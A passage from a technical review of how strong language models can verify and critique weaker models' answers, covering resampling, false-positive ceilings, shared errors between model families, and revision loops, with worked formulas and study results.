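| 1 | 55% | 65% | 36% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 93% | 50% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 46% | 46% |

With a single attempt, 65% of accepted answers are correct, matching the formula, but almost half of the questions have no accepted answer. The model can't solve 76% of these unanswered questions, so further attempts add mostly wrong answers. Between the fifth and tenth attempts, another 6% of the questions get an accepted answer, and nearly all of those answers are wrong.

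A check can also reduce the number of correct answers. In the first row, the weak model alone would get 40% right, but with a verifier and no second attempt it gets 36%. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Filtering a single attempt through a verifier cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and nothing replaced them. Iyengar's method for choosing settings from a small labelled sample used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

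Real problems can differ in difficulty nearly as much as those in the example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Researchers call this share coverage. It limits every method in this section, even with a perfect verifier, because a verifier can't select an answer that the weak model never wrote. With many more samples, coverage on the 128 problems reached 98%, so few of them were impossible for the weak model. But finding a rare correct answer requires an extremely good verifier. If one sample in a thousand is correct, a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.68 accepts so many wrong answers that only 0.3% of the answers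 it accepts are correct. Raising the TNR to 0.99 increases this to only 8%.

Majority voting needs no verifier because it returns the most common final answer, but it also misses correct answers that are rare. On the same problems, its accuracy stopped improving near 43%. Adding a second weak generator is another option, but weak models tend to fail on the same questions. When Iyengar combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, coverage rose by 1.6 points. It would have risen by about 5 if the two models' failures had been independent.

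### Filtering with GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the answers of all their generators. Their most favourable example comes from 181 mathematics problems in one difficulty band, which the models solved in 70–80% of attempts. Filtering reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the more accurate Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, or by about three quarters. Across the whole datasets, filtering closed 30–50% of the gap for most pairs of generators. That range is a better guide to what a developer should expect from a mixed set of questions.

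GPT-4o checked both Gemma models in this comparison, so the result is about which generator to use when GPT-4o is already the verifier. It doesn't show that Gemma2-9B with a verifier is better than GPT-4o alone. Some of the convergence may also come from GPT-4o solving the problems itself. If it accepts only answers that match its own, the accepted answers will be the ones GPT-4o would have given, including its mistakes, whichever model generated them.

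Gains were highest for generators of weak to medium ability, except on the hardest problems, so the best choice of generator depended on difficulty. Zhou and colleagues chose among three Gemma2 models by measuring how accurately the verifier judged each model's answers on half of the problems. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, this method selected the 2-billion-parameter model for the easiest problems, the 9-billion one for medium problems and the 27-billion one for hard problems. On the other half of the problems, the smaller models were nearly as accurate as the largest at the difficulty levels for which they had been selected, and they used less computation.

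### When a weaker verifier does as well

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between them narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and when the generator was strong. Both verifiers reliably recognised correct answers on the easy problems, and both struggled in the other two cases.

Neither verifier helped much in these cases, with gains of about 10 points at most and often less, so a developer who saved money by using a small verifier would still gain little. The strong verifier had its clearest advantage on problems between these extremes, when it checked weak or medium generators. A developer can find out which situation applies by having both verifiers judge a small labelled set of the generator's answers. If their balanced accuracies are close, the stronger one is unlikely to be worth its price.

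### What the check costs

In a case study, Zhou and colleagues asked whether GPT-4o is cheaper as a verifier than as a generator. They used the same 181 problems, with Qwen3-4B as the small generator.

| Set-up | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | none | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | none |
| Qwen3-4B, filtered by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

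They conclude that the pair matches GPT-4o while using 2.5 times fewer GPT-4o tokens, which would save a lot of money for someone who runs the small model on their own hardware and pays for GPT-4o.

However, this is a weak test of the idea. Qwen3-4B alone was already within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, so the verifier had little to correct. The pair beat GPT-4o by 0.2 points, or about a third of one problem.

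The token counts appear to be per response, since the experiment drew 64 answers per problem and 551 tokens is about the length of one solution. At 193 tokens each, 64 verdicts would take about 12,350 GPT-4o tokens, some 26 times as many as GPT-4o uses to answer the question once. A developer could avoid most of these verdicts by sampling one answer at a time and stopping when GPT-4o accepts one, since a generator that is right 94% of the time would seldom need a second attempt. The 193 tokens also seem to cover only what GPT-4o writes, not the solution it has to read before each verdict.

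The saving would shrink with a weaker generator. If the generator needs 1.8 attempts per accepted answer, as in the earlier example, a verifier that uses 193 tokens per verdict uses about 350 per question. On questions the generator can't solve, a good verifier rejects every answer, so the token count rises with each attempt.

### False positives set a ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that wrong answers that pass the verifier limit how much resampling can help, no matter how many samples the model generates. Their verifier was a set of unit tests, short programs that run the generated code and compare its output with the expected result. Models wrote solutions to two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers resampled until a solution passed the original tests, then measured correctness with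 much larger sets of hidden tests. In one task, a function had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

With unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy is the share of its passing solutions that are correct. If a strong model has a higher single-attempt accuracy, the weak model can't catch up by resampling. Many of the weaker models in the study couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited resampling, because a larger share of their passing solutions were wrong.

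This is consistent with the finding that strong generators' errors are harder to catch, because a weak model writes many more wrong solutions. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its errors, about 12% of its passing solutions are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its errors, about 3% of its passing solutions are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean this share of passing solutions that are wrong, which is one minus precision.

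They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong answer does harm. They gave a correct solution 1 point, gave no points when nothing passed, and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong solution that passed. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families, even when computation was treated as free. With a large enough penalty, making no attempts was best. As in the table of attempts above, this happened because most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model, so the tasks left after a few attempts were those where a passing solution was likely to be wrong. The effect was much stronger for some models than others. It built up slowly with the Code Llama models, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

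A strong language model also accepts some wrong answers, so it too puts a ceiling on accuracy, though not necessarily the same one. In the example with unsolvable questions, the ceiling was 46%, so any strong model with an accuracy above that would be more accurate answering the questions itself. Unlike the unit tests in this study, language models also reject some correct answers, but extra attempts can make up for that as long as the verifier accepts some of the correct answers.

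Researchers have found similar problems outside programming. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of mathematics solutions with grading by hand. Both measures of accuracy rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them remained. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), drawing more samples doesn't change the chance that a given accepted solution is wrong, but it makes a very hard problem more likely to yield at least one accepted solution, so more wrong solutions to hard problems can enter the training set.

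### Stricter thresholds and higher scores

If a verifier gives scores, a developer can raise the threshold for acceptance. This lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more correct ones, so it takes more attempts to get an accepted answer. The verifier's ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that on any one question, the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N depends only on this curve and the generator's accuracy. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the highest scores. If these are *r* times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, the limit is

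*a* × *r* / (*a* × *r* + 1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.40 and *r* = 10, the limit is 0.87. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows, but under mild assumptions resampling is more accurate for the same average number of samples. However, resampling is harder to run in parallel, and a developer can control how many samples it uses only indirectly, by setting the threshold.

A trial with few samples can't show whether drawing more will improve accuracy. With few samples, accuracy depends on how well the verifier removes the worst answers, while with many it depends on how well the verifier ranks the best. In one test, where Qwen3-1.7B answered a GSM8K question, two verifiers gave the same accuracy at first, but one improved well beyond the other as the number of samples grew.

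Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the ceiling from a different direction. They ask how far resampling falls short of a perfect selector, and for ordinary resampling their result simplifies to

shortfall = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *a* × *J* / *s*), where *J* = TPR + TNR − 1.

The shortfall equals one minus precision, or 0.35 for the weak generator in the first table. If the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, *J* is zero and the shortfall stays at 1 − *a*, the generator's own error rate. Developers may also want to limit how far the selected answers drift from what the generator normally writes. Ordinary resampling can exceed such a limit, so one proposed version sometimes keeps an answer the verifier rejected.

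Scores also allow a separate threshold for each generator. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger generator. When Iyengar instead set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger one. The reward models had given the larger generator higher scores overall. Part of the low TNR on strong generators may therefore come from a threshold that is too lenient for them, at least with reward models. A prompted verifier that answers only "Correct" or "Incorrect" has no threshold to adjust.

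Whether scores or verdicts pick better answers can depend on the benchmark. Iyengar tested a score that combined many judges and reward models on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, picking the top-scored of 4 to 64 answers gave an accuracy of 86–93%, compared with about 81% for picking among accepted answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking by the same score gave an accuracy of about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdicts.

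### Checking the same answer again

Instead of raising a threshold, a developer can ask the verifier for several verdicts on each answer and take the majority. This helps only if the verifier's mistakes differ from one verdict to the next. Majority voting raises the ceiling on a question when it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

On MATH-500, Iyengar drew verdicts from eight language-model judges, and at least six of them accepted a third of all wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it barely changed the accuracy of the selected answers.

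On GPQA, nine verdicts added 1.2 points with 4 samples per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Forecasts based on the judges' average TPR and TNR were roughly two to three times as high (3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points). They were too high because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar instead used the rates measured on each question in a labelled sample, the forecasts were within 0.2 points of the real gains.

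## How the similarity of the two models affects verification

A verifier is likely to accept a generator's wrong answer if it would have given the same wrong answer itself, however strong it is on other questions. Asking the verifier for several verdicts adds little if it makes the same mistake each time.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a weak generator answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. Verifiers A and B each answer the same questions, get 80 right, and accept the generator's answer when it matches their own. A's 20 errors all fall on questions the generator also got wrong. B's errors are independent of the generator's, so 12 fall on questions the generator got right and 8 on questions it got wrong.

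| | Verifier A (shared errors) | Verifier B (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| TPR | 100% | 80% |
| TNR | 50% | 80% |
| Precision | 75% | 86% |

Both verifiers give 80 correct verdicts, but the verifier gain is 15 points with A and 26 with B. B also rejects 12 correct answers, so a system that resamples would need more attempts with B.

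For any verifier that solves the question and compares answers,

false positive rate = *q* × *r*,

where *q* is the share of the generator's wrong answers that fall on questions the verifier also gets wrong, and *r* is the share of those on which both give the same wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions *r* is always 1, while *q* is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. With ten options, B would match the generator's wrong answer only about one time in nine, and its precision would rise to 98%. A would stay at 75% if it kept making exactly the generator's mistakes.

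### Checking within and across families

A model family is a set of related models, such as the different sizes of Llama 3. In a late 2025 study, Lu and colleagues compared checking within and across families, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Twenty-one were finished assistants from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The other 16 were base models, which have learned to predict text but lack the later training that makes a model follow instructions and reason at length. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, common sense, factual knowledge and three kinds of computer-generated problem.

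The researchers grouped the pairs by whether a model checked itself, another model in its family, or a model from another family. Verifier gain was smallest for self-checking, slightly larger within a family, and largest across families. Among the finished assistants, better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

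The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving, which leaves few errors that the same model could recognise in a second check. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 73–96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Self-checking also helped least in the resampling test on 144 pairs, as verifier gain had predicted. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns text into vectors. More similar solutions were associated with more false acceptances, both within and across families. They were also associated with lower gains across families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

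Training for reasoning widened the difference between how well models check their own answers and how well they check those of other families. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, compared with their base models. Both families then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became better at checking other families, with Qwen3 improving more.

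Checking helped more on tasks that were easier for the models, except when a model checked itself. Sudoku and 3SAT were among the tasks where checking helped most, but the puzzles were small. Each Sudoku grid had 12 blanks, and each 3SAT problem had at most eight variables, so there were at most 256 combinations to try for each 3SAT problem. Checking might help even more on larger puzzles.

The definition of verifier gain varies between papers, so comparisons need some care. The November 2025 version and its revision both define it as precision minus the generator's accuracy, but Zhang and Shrestha list it as that difference divided by the generator's accuracy. The study's conference abstract, *Beyond Solving*, reports the same main findings without a formula. An increase from 40% to 75% is a gain of 35 points as a difference and 87.5% as a ratio. The ratio also favours weak generators, since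 a 10-point increase counts as 100% when the generator's accuracy is 10% but only 12.5% when it is 80%.

The family comparison is harder to interpret because some "cross-family" pairs are closely related. The study counts a base model and its finished version as different families, and its DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek-R1's output. Including these pairs probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

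The second problem may instead exaggerate the cross-family advantage, because the three groups differ in their generators as well as in how those generators are related to the verifier. Qwen3 models were among the best solvers, so a Qwen3 verifier that checks its own family often faces strong generators, which make fewer errors and, as Zhou and colleagues found, errors that are harder to catch. Some of the cross-family advantage may therefore come from checking weaker models. To separate the effect of generator strength from that of similarity, researchers need to give the same answers to different verifiers.

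### Giving different verifiers the same answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that can read images. The models answered medical questions about images from five datasets, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them. After the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each model's errors were to spot, all six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70–90% of its own.

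Having the verifier commit to an answer first would not solve this problem. When the models answered again without seeing the original wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. A more specific check did somewhat better. When the new answer differed from the old one, the system identified a visual detail that could be used to choose between them and asked the model only about that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the verifier had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

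Self-checking is the extreme case of similarity, but a judge may also favor other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges chose the better of two responses to open-ended prompts and saw each pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The study compared how different judges treated the same family's responses, rather than how one judge treated different families. Qwen's responses were better on average, so the second comparison would have made its judge look biased for preferring them. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others.

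Controlling for human ratings of quality did not reduce this effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. A judge assigned its own family's text about twice the probability per token, and adjusting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%. A medical study from November 2026, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, also found that judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate the family effect. Both studies measure preferences, which don't translate directly into a false positive rate.

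*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on verdicts of right or wrong. Nine judge models marked written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity by how often two models chose the same options on a multiple-choice version, beyond what their accuracies would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score was weaker for large judges (0.35–0.45 for the three with at least 70 billion parameters) than for most small ones (0.60–0.65 for those with up to 9 billion).

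In one example of a strong model judging a weaker one from its own family, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, while Llama-3.1-70B marked 67% as correct. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B, at 51% against 41%.

Similarity may also partly explain a result that seemed to come from the generator's strength. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B caught far fewer of the wrong answers from Qwen3-32B than of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B is the stronger generator, but it also comes from the same developer as the verifier. Both differences could have lowered the TNR.

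### Models from different developers also share errors

A verifier from another developer is not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. The rate at which they chose the same wrong option corresponds to *r* in the formula above.

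On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others, which amounts to verification by solving and comparing. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

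Two more studies found high agreement between models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

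Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2 effective votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. For two models with the same average correlation, it gives 1.4 effective votes. The choice of pair matters because correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which correspond to 1.7 and 1.25 effective votes.

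### An experiment with planted errors

The results so far concern questions with short answers or choices between responses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested longer documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean, consisting of ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then inserted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song ran 900 checking sessions under ten conditions, using Opus 4.6 itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models listed problems but did not correct them.

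The main score was F1, which combines the share of reported problems that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Opus 4.6 in a fresh session scored 28.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that they are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0–27.0%, even though it comes from a different developer than the generator.

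The two models found partly different errors. In the first run with the same prompt, Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both models found. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, significantly more than the 64 that two fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 found. If the two models' detections had been independent, they would have found about 96 together, so they still tended to miss the same errors.

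The result doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one, because Song had only one model at each level of capability. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two sessions of GPT-5.4 found 76, but the difference was not significant. Opus 4.6 also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the main comparison used the first run, its best.

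The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched each reported problem to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Opus 4.6's 30 reports in the first run were in English. The program also counted genuine defects as false alarms if nobody had planted them. Song has no original output for any of the Opus 4.6 sessions, so nobody can check the records of those sessions against it.

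Planted errors are also a limited test of shared blind spots. Opus 4.6 added them deliberately in separate sessions, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes without noticing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for measuring a verifier's false acceptances on the generator's own errors, because a verifier that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

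The type of document seemed to matter as well. On code, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they suggest that a model from another developer isn't always the better checker.

### What a weak-strong pair from one family gives up

A strong model is likely to accept more of a weak model's errors when the two come from the same family. By a rough estimate based on figures from Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy on the larger leaderboard, with different developers and architectures, would choose the same wrong option in about 40% of the cases where both are wrong. With the same developer and architecture, this rises to about 54%.

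Suppose the weak model answers 40% of questions correctly. The verifier solves each question itself and compares answers. It accepts 90% of the weak model's correct answers, and it also fails on half of the questions the weak model gets wrong. If the two models are unrelated, the false positive rate is 20% and precision is 75%. If they are related, the false positive rate rises to 27% and precision falls by about 6 points, to 69%. Precision would fall further if related models also failed on the same questions more often, because that would raise *q* as well as *r*.

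A verifier from the same family as the weak model can still be the better choice if it is more capable. In this example, it would match the unrelated verifier if it got only 37% of the questions that the weak model misses wrong, instead of 50%. If two verifiers are equally capable, a developer has good reason to prefer the unrelated one, but a much weaker model from another family could easily be worse than a related one.

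A model's family is only a rough guide to which errors it will share with the model it verifies. In Gozel's test, Opus 4.8 gave high scores to Sonnet 5's faulty code for merging intervals, while Haiku 4.5 caught most of the failures, even though all three are Anthropic models. Testing each candidate verifier on a small set of the weak model's wrong answers would reveal such differences directly.

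## Sending criticism back for the weak model to act on

When a verifier rejects an answer, resampling throws the answer away and starts again. A developer can instead return it to the weak model for revision:

1. The weak model answers the question.
2. The strong model accepts the answer or flags it as wrong, with or without a written criticism.
3. If the strong model flagged the answer, the weak model reads the question, its old answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer.
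4. The system returns the new answer or goes back to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

The weak model, not a reviewer, writes the final answer.

### Detection, uptake and repair

A revision can fail at three points. On the question about numbers with three divisors, the strong model first has to identify Llama-3.1-8B's answer of 10 as wrong (detection). Llama then has to change its answer (uptake), and the new answer has to be 11 (repair). Llama would show uptake without repair if it added the missing prime 31 to its list but also added 27, which isn't prime, and so answered 12.

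The loop can also do harm, because the verifier may flag a correct answer and the weak model may then replace it with a wrong one. For one round,

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × TNR × *r* − *a* × (1 − TPR) × *b*,

where *r* is the share of flagged wrong answers that the weak model repairs and *b* is the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. Uptake is part of *r*, which equals the share of flagged wrong answers that change multiplied by the share of those changes that are right.

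Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and the verifier has a TNR of 0.85 and a TPR of 0.90. The verifier flags 51 of the 60 wrong answers, and with *r* = 0.20 the weak model corrects about 10 of them. The verifier also flags 4 of the 40 correct answers, and with *b* = 0.50 the weak model changes 2 of them to wrong answers. Accuracy therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

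| Change to the example | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| The weak model never spoils a correct answer (*b* = 0) | 0.50 |
| The verifier makes no mistakes (TPR = TNR = 1) | 0.52 |
| The weak model repairs twice as many errors (*r* = 0.40) | 0.58 |
| The weak model repairs every flagged error (*r* = 1) | 0.89 |

A perfect verifier would add only 4 points, because the weak model still fails to repair most of the errors the verifier points out. For weak models, *r* is usually what limits the gain.

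The last term of the formula matters more for an accurate generator. With the same verifier and the same *r* and *b*, the loop improves a generator's accuracy if it starts below about 77% and reduces it if it starts above that. A generator that is right 90% of the time would drop to 87%.

A revision is also a second attempt, so *r* should be compared with the fraction of flagged wrong answers that a fresh attempt would fix. If that fraction is also 20%, the criticism has added nothing.

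### Training a small model to revise

Early research on self-correction tested whether a model could improve its own work by criticising it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) examined programs written by CodeLlama-13b, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the gains were often modest once the computation used for repairs was counted. However, the models could use better criticism than they could write. Results improved significantly when a stronger model criticised a weaker model's programs, and 1.58 times as many repaired programs passed all their tests when an experienced programmer replaced GPT-4 as the critic.

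Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the decision to revise from the revision. They trained two small models, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B, to criticise and correct their own solutions. Each model wrote ten solutions to every training question. The researchers paired its wrong solutions with its correct ones and had it criticise each wrong solution step by step, with the correct one in view. They discarded criticisms that broke the required format or didn't end with the right answer, and then any that failed to lead the model to a correct revision. For Gemma-7B on the GSM8K mathematics problems, 4,623 of 52,669 criticisms remained. The researchers then trained the model to write a criticism of the first error and a corrected solution without being shown a correct solution.

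At test time, a verifier decided which answers to send back for a single revision. The researchers compared a verifier trained from the small model itself, GPT-4, and an "oracle" that used the answer key. GPT-4 supplied only a verdict, so the small model still wrote its own criticism. Gemma-7B started at 36.3% on GSM8K:

| Verifier | Answers sent back | Share of these correct after revision | Final accuracy |
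|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B's own | 27.9% | 14.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 17.1% | 42.5% |
| Oracle | 63.7% | 17.4% | 47.4% |

The oracle flags no correct answers, so its row follows the formula exactly: 0.363 + 0.637 × 0.174 = 0.474. GPT-4 sent back almost as many answers as the oracle did, and the revisions produced correct answers to 10.8% of all questions. Accuracy rose by only 6.2 points because some of the answers GPT-4 sent back were already correct. The pattern was the same for LLaMA-2-13B, whose accuracy rose from 37.2% to 37.5% with its own verifier and to 41.4% with GPT-4.

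A poor verifier can make the weak model less accurate. In a separate test, the researchers started from a version of LLaMA-2-13B that had trained on its own correct solutions and scored 42.7%. Accuracy fell to 31.5% with GPT-3.5 as the verifier and rose to 46.3% with GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier limits self-correction more than the model's ability to revise does. That fits the differences between the rows of the table, but the last row is low because the model revises poorly. Even with perfect verdicts, Gemma-7B failed to repair 83% of its errors. A strong verifier was of little use to it before the training taught it to revise, when it repaired only 2.1% of its errors and perfect verdicts therefore raised its accuracy by just 1.4 points.

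Later training methods have made small models better verifiers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones in each batch. When the models judged solutions written by another model, the share of correct verdicts rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training the models only to solve problems was less reliable. It barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse.

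Learning to verify also made the models better at solving. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained verifiers were about as accurate as models trained to solve, and the 7-billion-parameter verifier used roughly a quarter as many tokens. This weakens the 2024 finding that a small model needs an outside check to identify its errors. But even after training, the smallest model verified less accurately than the 7-billion-parameter model did before training, so a more capable verifier still has an advantage.

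### When correct criticism doesn't change the answer

Most studies report only the final accuracy, which doesn't show where the loop failed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured detection, uptake and repair separately on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They compared two ways of organising several copies of the same model, gpt-oss-120b:

- In the pipeline, one agent plans, a second writes the answer, and a third criticises it and decides whether to submit it or send it back.
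- In the open discussion, three equal agents work on a shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission.

In both, the agents could try again if a separate evaluator rejected the submitted answer.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful criticisms that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
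| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The first row shows what the paper calls the reviewer's precision, which is the share of its warnings that were correct. Elsewhere, a verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepted that were correct. The pipeline's critic was right more often when it gave a warning, but two thirds of its useful criticisms didn't change the answer. In one case, the critic wrote out the corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one.

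Uptake explains only part of the difference in repair. After useful criticism, the open discussion changed its answer 2.8 times as often and repaired it 5.6 times as often, so its changes were about twice as likely to be right (31% against 15%). Some of the difference in uptake comes from the rules, because any agent in the discussion could revise the shared answer directly. The discussion also used about 1.5 times as many tokens.

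The researchers then varied how the pipeline delivered its criticism. When they required the answering agent to acknowledge each criticism, uptake fell to 17.5% and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The agent could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer. Placing the criticism in the agent's working context raised the share solved to 86.3%, but uptake was 22.7%, below the original pipeline's. These results are only weak evidence that better delivery works by increasing uptake.

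The main agents were all the same model, so the experiment does not show how a capability gap affects the loop. A stronger critic might find more errors or explain them better, but a weaker model could still fail to act on the criticism.

High uptake isn't always an advantage. On a sample of 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B as the agents, the open discussion again had far higher uptake (74.2% against 9.2%), but the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%). An agent that readily changes its answer also changes more correct answers after false alarms. With the *r* and *b* values from the table above and the TPR and TNR from the earlier example, the discussion's values are better for a generator whose accuracy is below about 90%, and the pipeline's are better above that. A weak model has few correct answers to lose, so it usually has more to gain from following the criticism.

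### How much detail a weak model can use

Feedback can range from "wrong" to a near-complete solution. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested both a bare verdict and detailed feedback on programming tasks, allowing five attempts at each. The verdicts came from running real tests, so they were as reliable as the tests themselves. The detailed version showed up to two failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs. These are the shares of 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro that each model solved:

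| Model | Five independent attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
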